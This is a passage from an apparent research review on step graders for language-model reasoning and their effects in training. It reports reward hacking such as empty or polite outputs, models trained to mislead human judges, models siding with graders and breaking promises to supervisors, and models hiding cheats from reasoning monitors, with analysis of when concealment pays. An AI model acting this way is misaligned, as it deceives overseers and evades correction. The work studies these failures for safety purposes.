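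Length alone doesn't seem to explain the effect of padding. Math-Shepherd's correlation fell by 0.128 when Shihab and colleagues inserted restatements, but by only 0.012 when they inserted neutral filler. Text that resembles reasoning apparently lowered the correlation more than text that doesn't.

Some of the reaction to reordering may have been justified. In a sample, reviewers judged that 11.3% of the reordered solutions no longer made sense. The study removed only 313 of its 5,000 original solutions for any reason, so some reordered solutions that made no sense probably stayed in.

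Putting confident words such as "clearly" at the start of every step had little effect. It lowered the correlation by at most 0.02, and between 3% and 14% of solutions gained more than 10%, depending on the grader. Training a model against these graders would do little to encourage such words, unless it found a more effective way to use them.

All three changes had little effect on RLHFlow and the Llama judge, but neither is an obvious example to follow in building better graders. RLHFlow's scores already had almost no relationship with correctness, so the changes could do little to weaken it. The Llama judge could give only 1 for a solution with no mistakes or 0 for one with any, which hides small changes in its assessment.

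The unaltered correlations are also low. Averaging is probably part of the reason, since one bad step in the middle of a long solution barely lowers the mean.

### Wordier steps and broken logic

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found that making steps wordier hardly changed their scores. They used GPT-4o to alter solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. A good grader should ignore the four changes that kept the meaning and give lower scores for the four that damaged the reasoning or its match with the question. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for six of the eight.

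| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wordier steps | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unsupported assumption in the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| A different question altogether | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these graders detect fluent text rather than verify reasoning. That is too strong for Qwen, whose scores changed sharply when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. But the failures in the last two rows are hard to excuse. A solution about walking to work can't answer a question about the length of a rope, so its score should collapse when it is paired with that question. The averages and the paper's text conflict on which grader missed this mismatch more often, but both indicate that at least one often missed it.

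Other changes that graders didn't penalize may be less serious. In the paper's example of an unsupported assumption, the solution states without justification that two numbers are both greater than 20. If no later step depends on this, a lenient grader could reasonably accept it. Leaving out the question may also matter less, because readers can often work it out from the solution.

The two studies tested different changes on Qwen. Shihab and colleagues added new steps, which raised many of its scores, while Tiwari and colleagues added words to existing steps, which did not change them. The two teams also combined the step scores differently. Tiwari and colleagues scored a whole solution by its lowest step score for Qwen and by its last step score for Skywork. Padding can raise the lowest score only if it changes how the grader scores the original steps. If the lowest of four steps scores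 0.2, for example, adding ten steps at 0.9 leaves the lowest score at 0.2 but raises the average.

So the weakness to padding may come more from how a developer combines the step scores than from how Qwen reads each step. Nobody in either study scored the same padded solutions both ways, which would settle the question. Taking the minimum has its own drawback, because it gives a model no credit for attempting anything beyond its safest step.

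Tiwari and colleagues also searched for text that would raise scores as much as possible. The strings they found for a small version of Skywork were 100 word-pieces long and consisted largely of connectives such as "therefore" and "thus" and bits of formatting. Attaching such a string to flawed solutions to new problems raised the average score from 0.31 to 0.92, but the test covered only eight solutions, and the search used the grader's internal workings, which a model in training doesn't see. The same method raised the larger Skywork's score by only 0.06 and slightly lowered Qwen's. Optimised strings of reasoning-like phrases can therefore have a large effect on a weak grader, even though adding "clearly" throughout a solution does very little.

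### Language models as judges

General language models can explain their verdicts, so people can check their reasons too. In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), people with university degrees reviewed two models' judgments of individual steps and counted a judgment as correct only if both the verdict and the reason were acceptable. They accepted 66.8% of GPT-4o's judgments and 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These models date from 2024, and newer ones are considerably better at mathematics. The standard was also stricter than for process reward models, which give no reasons to check.

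Graders appear to give better verdicts when they write out their reasons first. Xiong and colleagues compared two graders built from the same model with the same kind of labels. One gave a verdict immediately and scored 39.7 on ProcessBench. The other analysed the step first, was trained by reinforcement learning to reach the right verdict, and scored 61.9. Because the two graders differed in both analysis and training, the researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a grader that gave no written analysis. In that comparison, which used slightly different labels, leaving out the analysis lowered the score from 60.5 to 47.9.

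This seems to support making the grader accountable too, but the comparison with people is limited. The judge was rewarded for agreeing with a label, not for writing an analysis that sounded convincing, so it was closer to a forecaster held accountable for accuracy than to one held accountable for process.

The experiments provide less evidence on whether language-model judges share people's weakness for particular arguments. Padding, the nearest equivalent here to the irrelevant facts about Robert, barely affected the Llama judge. But Sun and colleagues' damaged solutions, which often got full marks from leading models, are a reason not to read too much into that. A judge whose grades barely change when someone adds a redundant step can still fail to notice that an essential one is missing. Neither Shihab and colleagues nor Tiwari and colleagues tested whether adding a decoy raises a solution's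 grade.

Shihab and colleagues tried combining a process reward model with a language model by taking the lower of Math-Shepherd's score and the Llama judge's. This was the best of the three defences they tried, but it flagged only 34% of reordered solutions and 19% of padded ones, and it wrongly flagged 5% or 6% of unaltered solutions.

### Where graders do well

Graders can often pick out a correct solution from many attempts. Lightman and colleagues tested theirs on more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts at each. The solution their step grader ranked highest was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. In one hand-picked example, the step grader ranked a correct solution first on a trigonometry problem that the model solved about once in a thousand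 attempts.

Graders do best on ordinary mistakes in fairly easy problems. Qwen-PRM-7B, which rejected only 31% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, scored 81.8 on the school-level part of ProcessBench. That score requires judging at least 71% of the flawed solutions correctly. The mistakes in ProcessBench are ones that models made while solving problems, and graders may recognise these more easily than the errors in PRMBench.

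Step graders are also useful when a solution reaches the correct answer despite a flawed step. Among solutions with correct answers, the ProcessBench annotators found a flawed step in 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH problems and 51.8% for Omni-MATH problems. A program that compares only final answers would accept all of these flawed solutions, so even a step grader that misses many mistakes could improve on it.

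Graders also get worse as problems get harder. Zheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, and its ProcessBench score fell from 68.2 on grade-school problems to 44.3 on Omni-MATH. Math-Shepherd, which was trained on automatic labels, fell from 47.9 to 23.8. The score of o1-mini, a general model that reasons at length before answering and had no special training as a grader, fell much less, from 93.2 to 82.4.

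## What models learn when trained on step grades

Testing a grader on finished solutions can miss its worst weaknesses. If a grader gives a phrase too much credit, the error does little harm while few solutions contain the phrase, but a model trained on the grader's scores may learn to write it every time.

### The early case for grading steps

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared step grading with answer grading on grade-school mathematics. According to a summary by Lightman and colleagues, the two methods led to similar final performance, but step grading made models less likely to reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. This counts against the argument, which implies that step grading makes reasoning less sound. However, graders also make the fewest mistakes on grade-school problems.

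Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison a year later with a stronger model, more human labels and harder problems. Their step grader picked a correct solution to 78.2% of 500 competition problems. It beat both majority voting and a grader trained on final answers, and its lead grew when there were more solutions to choose from.

The two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller, fairer test. They used their large step grader in place of human labellers and trained small graders on identical solutions. Some learned from a mark for every step, some from the large grader's verdict on the whole solution, and some from a check of the final answer. Marks for every step worked best regardless of the amount of data. Whole-solution verdicts worked better than answer checks, probably because answer checks accept false positives like the garden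 fence solution.

But in this work "process supervision" refers to how the grader was trained. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. They used the scores only to choose among its finished solutions, so the model could not adapt to the grader's mistakes. The results are good evidence for using step scores to choose solutions, but they provide little evidence about premise 3, that training makes whatever scores well more likely.

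### Training on step scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, by reinforcement learning on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Step scores were the only reward. The researchers counted correct answers but did not reward them.

| Grader | How step scores became a reward | What happened to the reward | What happened to accuracy |
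|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (1.5B) | score of the last step | rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | stayed near zero, with a peak of 3–4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | lowest step score | reached 1.0 within 100 training steps | fell to 0% |

With the Skywork grader, the model learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. With the Qwen grader, it learned to answer every question with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step".

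That sentence makes no claim, so a grader that looks only for mistakes gives it full marks, but a human grader would reject it immediately. The failure occurs because the score doesn't depend on whether a solution makes progress. It is weaker evidence about reasoning that merely looks good.

The Skywork run is closer to that worry. Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the higher reward came from style. They had the trained model attempt problems from the 2025 competition, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. If the grader had been responding to better reasoning, its scores should have hardly changed.

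| Solutions to the 2025 problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.246 |
| Model after training | 0.641 |
| Model after training, solutions reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the average by 0.395. Rewording lowered it by 0.169, or 43% of the gain, so a large part of what the model had learned was how to phrase things.

Much of the other 57%, which Tiwari and colleagues call the content component, may come from wrong content that the grader scores highly rather than from better reasoning, since accuracy had barely moved in training. The 43% is also uncertain because the paper gives no scores for reworded solutions from the untrained model, which would show how much rewording alone lowers a score. That loss is probably small, since rewording ordinary solutions lowered a larger Skywork grader's scores by only 0.02 on average.

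The contrast between 0.02 and 0.169 is perhaps the most useful result in the paper. Wording seemed not to affect the larger grader's scores for ordinary solutions, but it strongly affected the scores of solutions from a model trained against a grader of the same family. The two graders differ in size, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that a grader can pass a test on existing solutions and still have a weakness that training will expose.

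These runs also tested step grading under close to the worst possible conditions, because a model this small almost never solves an AIME problem. If it is right 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one correct solution. In the other groups, the grader can only prefer one wrong solution to another. The runs are a poor test of premise 2 because there were hardly any right steps for wrong ones to outscore. The experiment shows that training teaches a model to produce what a grader overrates, but not that the same grader would make a model worse if it could already solve the problems.

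### Scoring by the weakest step

Step scores did better with more capable models and easier problems. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition problems. Before training, the models already solved 61% to 72% of a standard set of such problems. The researchers built their own step grader from the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had released.

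Cheng and colleagues found that what a model learns depends heavily on how training divides credit among the steps. The usual method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all the steps after it. They instead gave the worst step's score to that step and every step before it, and gave later steps nothing. The table uses invented scores to show both methods applied to a failed solution.

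| Step | Score | Credit if scores are added | Credit by weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.8 |
| Describes a plan | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Makes a mistake | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Gives an answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

When step scores are added together, restating the problem earns credit even if the solution fails, while the attempt to solve it loses credit. A model trained this way learns to talk about problems without solving them. In the experiments, training with summed scores collapsed after about 25 updates. By the 80th update, one model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training.

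Scoring by the weakest step kept training stable for more than 200 updates, and the models improved. It also removes the reward for padding.

However, nothing in this method makes a model finish its work. If the solution in the table had stopped after the plan, its lowest score would have been 0.9 instead of −0.8. In all of Cheng and colleagues' experiments with step scores alone, the models eventually found ways to earn high scores without solving anything, which researchers call reward hacking. The models wrote things like "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The grader scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score for a polite remark can't reflect the lack of mathematics after it.

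Tiwari and colleagues saw the same failure with the Qwen grader, where the reward was also the lowest step score. It came much later here, after about 270 updates in one run, most likely because these models could earn good scores for a while by solving problems properly. This is a guess, since the two studies also used different graders.

A third kind of reward hacking arose because one way of comparing attempts happened to penalise solutions with more steps. The model responded by writing everything as a single, very long step, which left the grader with no separate steps to check.

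### Adding answers that a program can check

As a remedy, Cheng and colleagues kept step scores on every problem and also rewarded correct final answers on a random tenth of them. They compared this mixture with step scores alone and with answer checks on every problem. The table gives the average result on five mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Checked answers only | Step scores and some checked answers |
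|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

(The paper prints 49.3% for step scores on the second model, but the five results it lists average 48.3%.)

The mixture came first for all three models, with only a tenth as many checked answers as the answers-only method used. Nearly all of its five-point lead on the second model came from one test of only 40 questions, on which it got 33 right and each of the other methods got 24. On the other two models, its lead was two to four points and did not depend on that test. Step scores also sped up training, with models needing about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

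The column for step scores alone needs more caution. All the results come from the best saved version of each model, so they leave out what happened after reward hacking set in. The researchers could see the hacking because they were checking final answers in the background, even in runs where those answers didn't affect training. A developer who uses step scores because there are no answers to check would have seen the reward go up and might not have known when to stop.

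This is good evidence about premise 4, which holds that nothing else in training corrects the gap between score and soundness. A small number of checked answers narrowed the gap enough to stop the models from writing birthday greetings. But checking answers could not show whether the reasoning behind the right ones was sound, and the tests didn't measure that either.

Training on step grades can fail even when final answers are also checked. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in the reward, training went well for 360 updates and then collapsed within five. The model had begun to produce long, repetitive text that still ended in the right answer, so it passed the answer check, and the step grader's training had not included such text. The researchers tried marking repetitive solutions as wrong, but the model switched to kinds of repetition that their detector missed.

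A stricter design would count the quality of the reasoning only when the answer is right. Cheng and colleagues add the step and answer rewards together, so high step scores can still raise the reward for a wrong solution. If training multiplied them instead, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, "Thank you" would get no reward, however high its step scores. The grader would then affect only how solutions with the right answer compare with each other. For example, it could score the one that adds up the four sides of the garden above the one that multiplies two of them. It might still score a tidy solution above a better one, but its scores could no longer reward wrong answers.

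This design would have protected Tiwari and colleagues' small model from reward hacking, but it would have taught the model almost nothing, because nearly all its attempts would have scored 0. Like any check on answers, the design also doesn't work where the answers are unknown.

### Better graders, and graders that keep up

A developer can try to repair a grader whenever the model finds a weakness, instead of limiting what the grader can do. Lightman and colleagues did something similar. They had people label wrong solutions that their grader rated highly, then retrained the grader. In a small-scale test, choosing solutions this way taught a grader about 2.6 times as efficiently as choosing them at random. But when they repeatedly retrained the model that chose the solutions, the process became unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the resulting graders were no better.

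Retraining is more practical if labels are easy to get. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a step grader using only final answers as labels. Their method assumes that a solution with a wrong answer contains at least one bad step and that a solution with a right answer contains none. From many solutions, the grader learns which steps tend to cause failure. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a grader can find the first mistake, their best grader averaged 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the strongest rival trained on the same data.

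Jia and colleagues didn't use the grader to train a model that solves problems. They describe reinforcement learning guided by step scores as prone to reward hacking, and suggest that because their grader takes few resources to train, it could be retrained alongside the model. They also acknowledge that their assumption is sometimes false. For example, when a model gets the right length of fence by calculating an area, the grader learns to treat that step as correct.

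Training models and their graders together has a further risk. Yang and colleagues warn that the two can adapt to each other while performance by any independent measure stagnates or declines. They also argue that a reward is easier to exploit when it depends less on independent evidence. That would explain why step supervision worked well for the chess models whose claims about each position could be checked by a program.

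Another approach is to reward progress as well as the absence of mistakes. Xiong and colleagues labelled each step by whether it changes the model's chance of reaching the right answer, which they estimated from sampled continuations. A step that raises the chance from 10% to 50% is worth more than one that lowers it from 60% to 55%, whereas a simpler rule would approve both because success is still possible. An opening remark that makes no claim should barely change the chance, so a reward for progress would give a model little reason to stop there. However, Xiong and colleagues used these labels to train a judge, not to directly reward the model solving the problems.

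DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts in its 2025 paper on R1. Cheng and colleagues note this and also cite the paper for the problem of reward hacking. Deciding what counts as a step is also hard. Many systems start a new step at every blank line, which Xiong and colleagues show can separate an equation from the sentence that explains it, leaving the grader to judge an incomplete piece of reasoning.

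DeepSeek's experience and Cheng and colleagues' results are compatible. DeepSeek focused R1's training on problems whose answers a program could check, and Cheng and colleagues found that for such problems step scores mainly sped up training and added a few points. A developer with plenty of checked answers could reasonably decide that these gains aren't worth the risk of reward hacking.

### Models that learned to convince people

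All these graders were programs, and a person might be harder to fool. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward that imitates people's approval. The people judged whole answers rather than separate steps, but the answers included arguments that could persuade them.

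In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Wen and colleagues paid people to judge the model's outputs on 250 questions of each kind, with bonuses for judging correctly. Readers had three minutes for each answer and programmers had ten for each program. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

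For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on a reward based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another on a reward based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they observed that people checking code typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for a problem. The table shows changes in percentage points after training.

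| Task and reward | Outputs that people approved | Judgments that were mistaken | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | +15.6 | +24.1 |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | +7.4 | +23.5 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | +14.4 | +18.3 |

Approval rose in every case, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise there did not come from training removing the wrong answers that were easiest to spot. In the first row, readers accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. Overall, they then misjudged 58.5% of answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

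The trained reading models selected or invented evidence to suit their answers, and gave consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the tests people tend to try but failed others. Nobody had asked the models to do this. These results are the clearest evidence in this literature that training on approval can make unsound work more defensible to human judges. They also fit the weaker claim that errors that survive grading are harder to notice.

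Chang and colleagues scored forecasters on their process, and those forecasters also became more persuasive. But this helped their readers, who were usually persuaded by good information. The difference may be that the forecasters were honest and had access to the facts, whereas training rewarded these models equally for real and invented evidence.

The study does not show what training on step grades would do. Its models were small even for 2024, and three minutes is very little time to check a claim against a passage of several thousand words. Someone who has to mark every step might notice invented evidence that a hurried reader of the whole argument would miss. The programming result also partly reflects narrow tests, since that model's reward came from a program rather than a person it had to persuade.

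### Siding with the grader

These experiments don't require a model to have any idea of its grader, but more recent research has looked for signs that some models have one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, list several such signs from other developers' reports. For instance, early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 wrote out guesses about what a grader would check and adjusted their work accordingly.

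A model's writing about graders may reveal little about why it acts, so Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed and measured the effect. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards code with single quotation marks and users prefer double ones. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. The choice makes no difference to how the code runs. If each copy then uses the quotation marks its supposed grader rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over the user's.

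The documents have to describe the grader's taste as conflicting with what users want because of a problem in earlier trials. A model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it and change its code to help them.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capability training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more. The results changed much less over the run when the documents set users against the company's leadership, or either of them against an invented European law. So the later versions had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

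In a more serious test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

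| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so learning what the grader wanted did not make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, and it then kept its promise even though the documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. Its honesty depended on what it believed about the grader, which is worrying because that belief could easily be wrong or out of date.

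This resembles Tetlock's acceptability heuristic, but people rely on that heuristic mostly before they have committed themselves, whereas even a promise to someone else had little effect on the late version.

The evidence comes from one training run, and the rise was weak or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. Training on invented documents might also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. Two models that Redwood Research trained to cheat on coding tests provide some support. On one coding choice, that training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

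None of these results came from step grading. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the main cause is reinforcement learning on outcomes, and the two cheating models were rewarded for passing tests, with no supervision of their reasoning. So a developer who avoids step grades can still end up with a model that attends to its grader. It is unclear whether step grades would strengthen this tendency. They would give a model many more clues about what the grader rewards, but they might also leave it fewer ways to earn a reward by cheating.

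## Whether grading changes the reasoning or only what is written

A model that attends to its grader might reason differently, or it might only write something different. In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock asked the same about people, whether accountability changes how they think or only what they say they think. A student who expects an interview about Robert may come to believe that Robert's tennis matters, or may only plan to tell the interviewer that it does.

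### Private notes and public opinions

Experimenters can separate changes in reasoning from changes in what people say by varying when people learn that they will have to justify their judgment. Suppose half of a mock jury learns this before reading the evidence and the other half learns it afterwards. Both halves know by the time they give their verdict, so both have the same reason to say something acceptable. If the first half weighs the evidence differently from the second, the early warning must have affected how they read it.

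Another clue is that the Dutch judges and lawyers who expected to explain themselves to colleagues remembered more of the case. They had probably read it more carefully, because people can't recall evidence they never took in, even if they claim to have considered it.

A third method is to ask for a confidential report as well as a public one. Tetlock and colleagues told people to expect a liberal or conservative discussion partner. Their written thoughts were confidential, but their policy ratings were not. The table shows the average number of thoughts on each side among people who wrote their thoughts before giving their ratings.

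| Expected audience | Liberal thoughts | Conservative thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| A liberal | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| A conservative | 1.49 | 0.93 |

People's private thoughts also moved towards the audience's views, so they were not just adjusting their public answers. When the researchers controlled for the number of liberal and conservative thoughts, the shift in public opinions shrank but remained significant. Accountability seems to have changed what people thought and, to some extent, what they were willing to say beyond that.

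The method depends on participants writing their notes honestly. They knew a conversation was coming, and some may have used the notes to rehearse for it. Tetlock and Boettger had different evidence that accountability changed more than the public answer, since their accountable students became cautious only when they had irrelevant facts to think about.

### What grading could do to a model

Written reasoning looks like a model's confidential notes, and developers treat it that way when they read it for signs of misconduct. Grading it is like telling Tetlock's participants that their notes will count towards a mark. The notes might become more thoughtful, but they would be worse evidence of what the participants had been thinking.

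Training a model on grades for its written reasoning can have at least three results: the reasoning improves, it gets worse, or the text changes while the model behaves as before. The grader's scores can rise in all three cases, so developers can't tell from the scores which has happened. To find out, they need to measure the model's behaviour without relying on the text, for example by running its code against tests it has never seen, and then check how well the text matches that behaviour.

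| Result of grading | Behaviour, measured without the text | What the text reveals about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning | improves | as much as before, or more |
| Worse reasoning | gets worse | more or less than before |
| Changed text only | stays the same | usually less |

These results can also occur together. A model could solve more problems while its written reasoning becomes harder to read, and a developer would then have to decide how much readability to give up for the extra accuracy.

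The simplest comparison is between two copies of a model trained the same way, except that only one has its reasoning graded. Without the ungraded copy, a developer can't tell whether grading caused a change.

Another test is to alter a step and see what happens to the answer. Suppose a model working on the garden fence has written that each side is 4 metres long, and a researcher changes this to 5 metres before the model continues. If the answer becomes 20, the model was using that line. If the answer is still 16, the model may have worked it out without the line, or it may have noticed that the line no longer matched the question. Noticing the mismatch is a sign of good reasoning, so researchers have to check whether the model comments on it.

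*Monitoring Monitorability* proposes several such tests. Some intervene on the task, and others measure whether a reader can work out properties of the result. Tiwari and colleagues' rewording test is also useful because it showed how much of a model's higher reward came from style, but it could not show whether the model's behaviour had become easier to predict from its text.

### A penalty applied by accident

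Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty meant to discourage a model from cheating on its tasks was accidentally applied to its written reasoning as well. The written reasoning changed, but the behaviour did not improve. The run did not produce any model that Google released. Vincent Cheng (2026) drew attention to the results on the forum LessWrong, in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

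During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

A rough calculation combines these figures. It starts from 100 cases of cheating and assumes that cheating rose by 26%, as the signs of it did.

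| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Cheats it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All cheats | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, unmentioned cheats became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Cheating-related words fell by 61%, so the model probably also wrote less about the cheats it did mention. A monitor that looks for any admission would therefore have been weakened less than the 61% drop implies, though it would still have missed more than a third of the cheats by the end.

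Google also looked at a comparable run in which the program that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning cheats at about the same rate throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to write less about cheating. It is weaker evidence about why cheating increased, which may have happened simply because cheating earned reward.

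The evidence comes from one small run that nobody designed as an experiment, and it concerns a penalty for cheating, not a grade for whether a step of mathematics is correct. Still, it is a clear case of training that made a model's reasoning look better to a reader without making its work more honest.

### When hiding pays

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) explains results of this kind with a simple model of training. In the model, cheating is penalised only when a monitor detects it, so training can favour either honest work or better concealment, depending on which yields more reward.

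A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Completing a task earns 1 point, and a cheat always completes it. The monitor catches 90% of open cheats and 20% of concealed ones, and each detected cheat loses 1 point. Concealment subtracts 0.1 points, perhaps because it makes the work a little harder. Open cheating then earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average, and concealed cheating earns 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. Honest work earns an average equal to the model's chance of solving the task.

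| Chance of solving the task honestly | What pays most without a penalty | What pays most with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | open cheating | honest work |
| 50% | open cheating | concealed cheating |
| 0% | open cheating | concealed cheating |

The same penalty leads the model to work honestly on easy tasks but hide its cheating on hard ones. In general, under Hochberg's condition, concealed cheating replaces open cheating when concealment reduces the model's reward by less than the penalty would and still leaves it with more reward than honest work. A developer who tested the penalty only on tasks the model can usually solve would conclude that it prevents cheating.

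Impossible tasks are the hardest to deal with because honest work on them earns no reward. In this example, the monitor would have to catch 90% of concealed cheats to remove the incentive to hide cheating. A much larger penalty would also work, but it would do more damage whenever the monitor wrongly flagged an honest solution as cheating.

A model may be able to keep a cheat out of its written reasoning with almost no effort, since it only has to leave out a sentence. This is harder if the model needs to write out its plan to carry out the cheat. That may be why monitoring the reasoning can still reveal a lot about a long and complicated cheat, even when a simple one doesn't show up in it.

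Hochberg finds that two other approaches do not always favour concealment. One is to stop rewarding cheating, for example by fixing the test that the cheat exploits. The other is to reward the model for honestly reporting that it can't solve a task. In the example, a reward of 0.75 for such a report would exceed the 0.7 from concealed cheating, but the model would then also give up on tasks that it had a 60% chance of solving.

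Hochberg proposes checking whether a penalty has worked by comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one. Suppose both flag 40% of solutions before training. If the training monitor flags 5% afterwards and the independent one still flags 35%, the model has probably learned to avoid detection by the training monitor. This inference requires knowing how accurate both monitors are, because an independent monitor that had become oversensitive would produce the same gap.

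Hochberg also analysed 266 published training runs of language models. Some developers look for misconduct with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, but training can change that activity so that the probe stops working. Scoring the model's outputs on internal representations that training had not changed revealed some problems the probe had missed. Other failures showed up only in checks of behaviour, so an independent reader of the text is not enough.

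### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

Some developers respond to this risk by not scoring written reasoning. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accidental run as an example of why. Anthropic likewise treated it as an error when the program that assigned rewards had access to some of its models' reasoning.

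The policy grew out of a broader concern about keeping reasoning readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect what monitors can learn from a model's reasoning. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly describes the ability to monitor models this way as useful but easy to lose. It recommends that developers publish standard tests of how clear and faithful their models' reasoning is.

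The reason for the policy is that using a model's written reasoning as a training target may make it less reliable as evidence. If a monitor finds a model planning to fake a test result, the developer can stop the model, investigate the cause and repair the faulty test. Penalising the model for writing down the plan might instead remove the developer's only warning.

Under this policy, the developer gives up a way of correcting bad steps. Someone who reads the faulty garden fence solution can see the mistake, but nobody can mark the step wrong in training. Correct answers with a flawed step behind them are common on hard problems, as the ProcessBench annotations showed.

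Checking the answers to more varied problems would correct some of these errors. When nobody can check the answers, a developer who also doesn't grade the reasoning steps has little to train on.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by using step grades only to choose among finished solutions or to send doubtful ones to a person for review. But if they then train the next model on the highest-graded tenth, reasoning that graders like will become more common, even though the grades were never used as rewards.

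Another compromise is to leave the reasoning ungraded and grade an explanation that the model writes afterwards. Users can then get a clear, checked explanation without the model being rewarded for tidying up its reasoning. But the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, so it is a poor substitute for the reasoning when someone is investigating misconduct. Training on the explanation might also change how the model writes its reasoning, since the same model produces both.

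### The case for checking steps anyway

Google's accidental penalty punished the model for statements that may have been true. The sentence "I will print the expected result instead of calculating it", for example, accurately describes a cheat. A grader that penalises signs of cheating would mark it down, but one that checks only whether each step is correct should not. The accident is therefore a better argument against penalising admissions of cheating than against penalising incorrect steps.

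The effect of grading also depends on whether the model needs the written reasoning to reach its answer. In a long calculation, the answer may depend on an intermediate result, so training the model to write that result correctly should improve the answer too. But a model can usually fake a test result without first writing that it will, so penalising such statements may leave the behaviour unchanged.

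This suggests that step grading is safest where a program can check the steps and the model has to use them. The chess models trained with step supervision are the most encouraging example. Computer-checked proofs are an even stronger case, because the developer wants the proof itself, and it doesn't have to show how the model found it.

Even in these cases, a correctness check can reject a false statement but can't show whether the model has left something out. A model might guess an answer or take it from a leaked solution, then write a valid derivation, and every step would pass. The derivation would be enough for someone who only wanted a proof, but not for someone who wanted to know whether the model had cheated.

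Habits learned in one area may also spread to others. A model rewarded for clean mathematical reasoning might write cleaner reasoning when it works as an agent, with fewer of the doubts and asides that help a monitor. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on mathematics, one with checked step scores and one without, then giving both coding tasks on which they could cheat. If both copies cheated equally often but the first mentioned it less, the step scores would have made the model harder to monitor.

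### How much the reasoning still reveals

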